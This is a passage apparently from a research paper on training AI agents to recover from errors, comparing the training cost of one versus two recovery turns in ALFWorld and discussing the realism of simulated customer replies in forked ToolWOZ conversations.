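Training on later recovery turns also takes longer. In ALFWorld, one recovery turn increased the time per training step by 12%, including the extra scoring, but two increased it by 94%, because the second requires replaying the environment up to that point. In a conversation, the simulated customer would have to reply to the agent's first repair attempt before the teacher could suggest a second. The forked ToolWOZ conversations show that researchers can restart a dialogue in this way, but if the reply to the first attempt were unrealistic, the agent would practise its second in the wrong situation.
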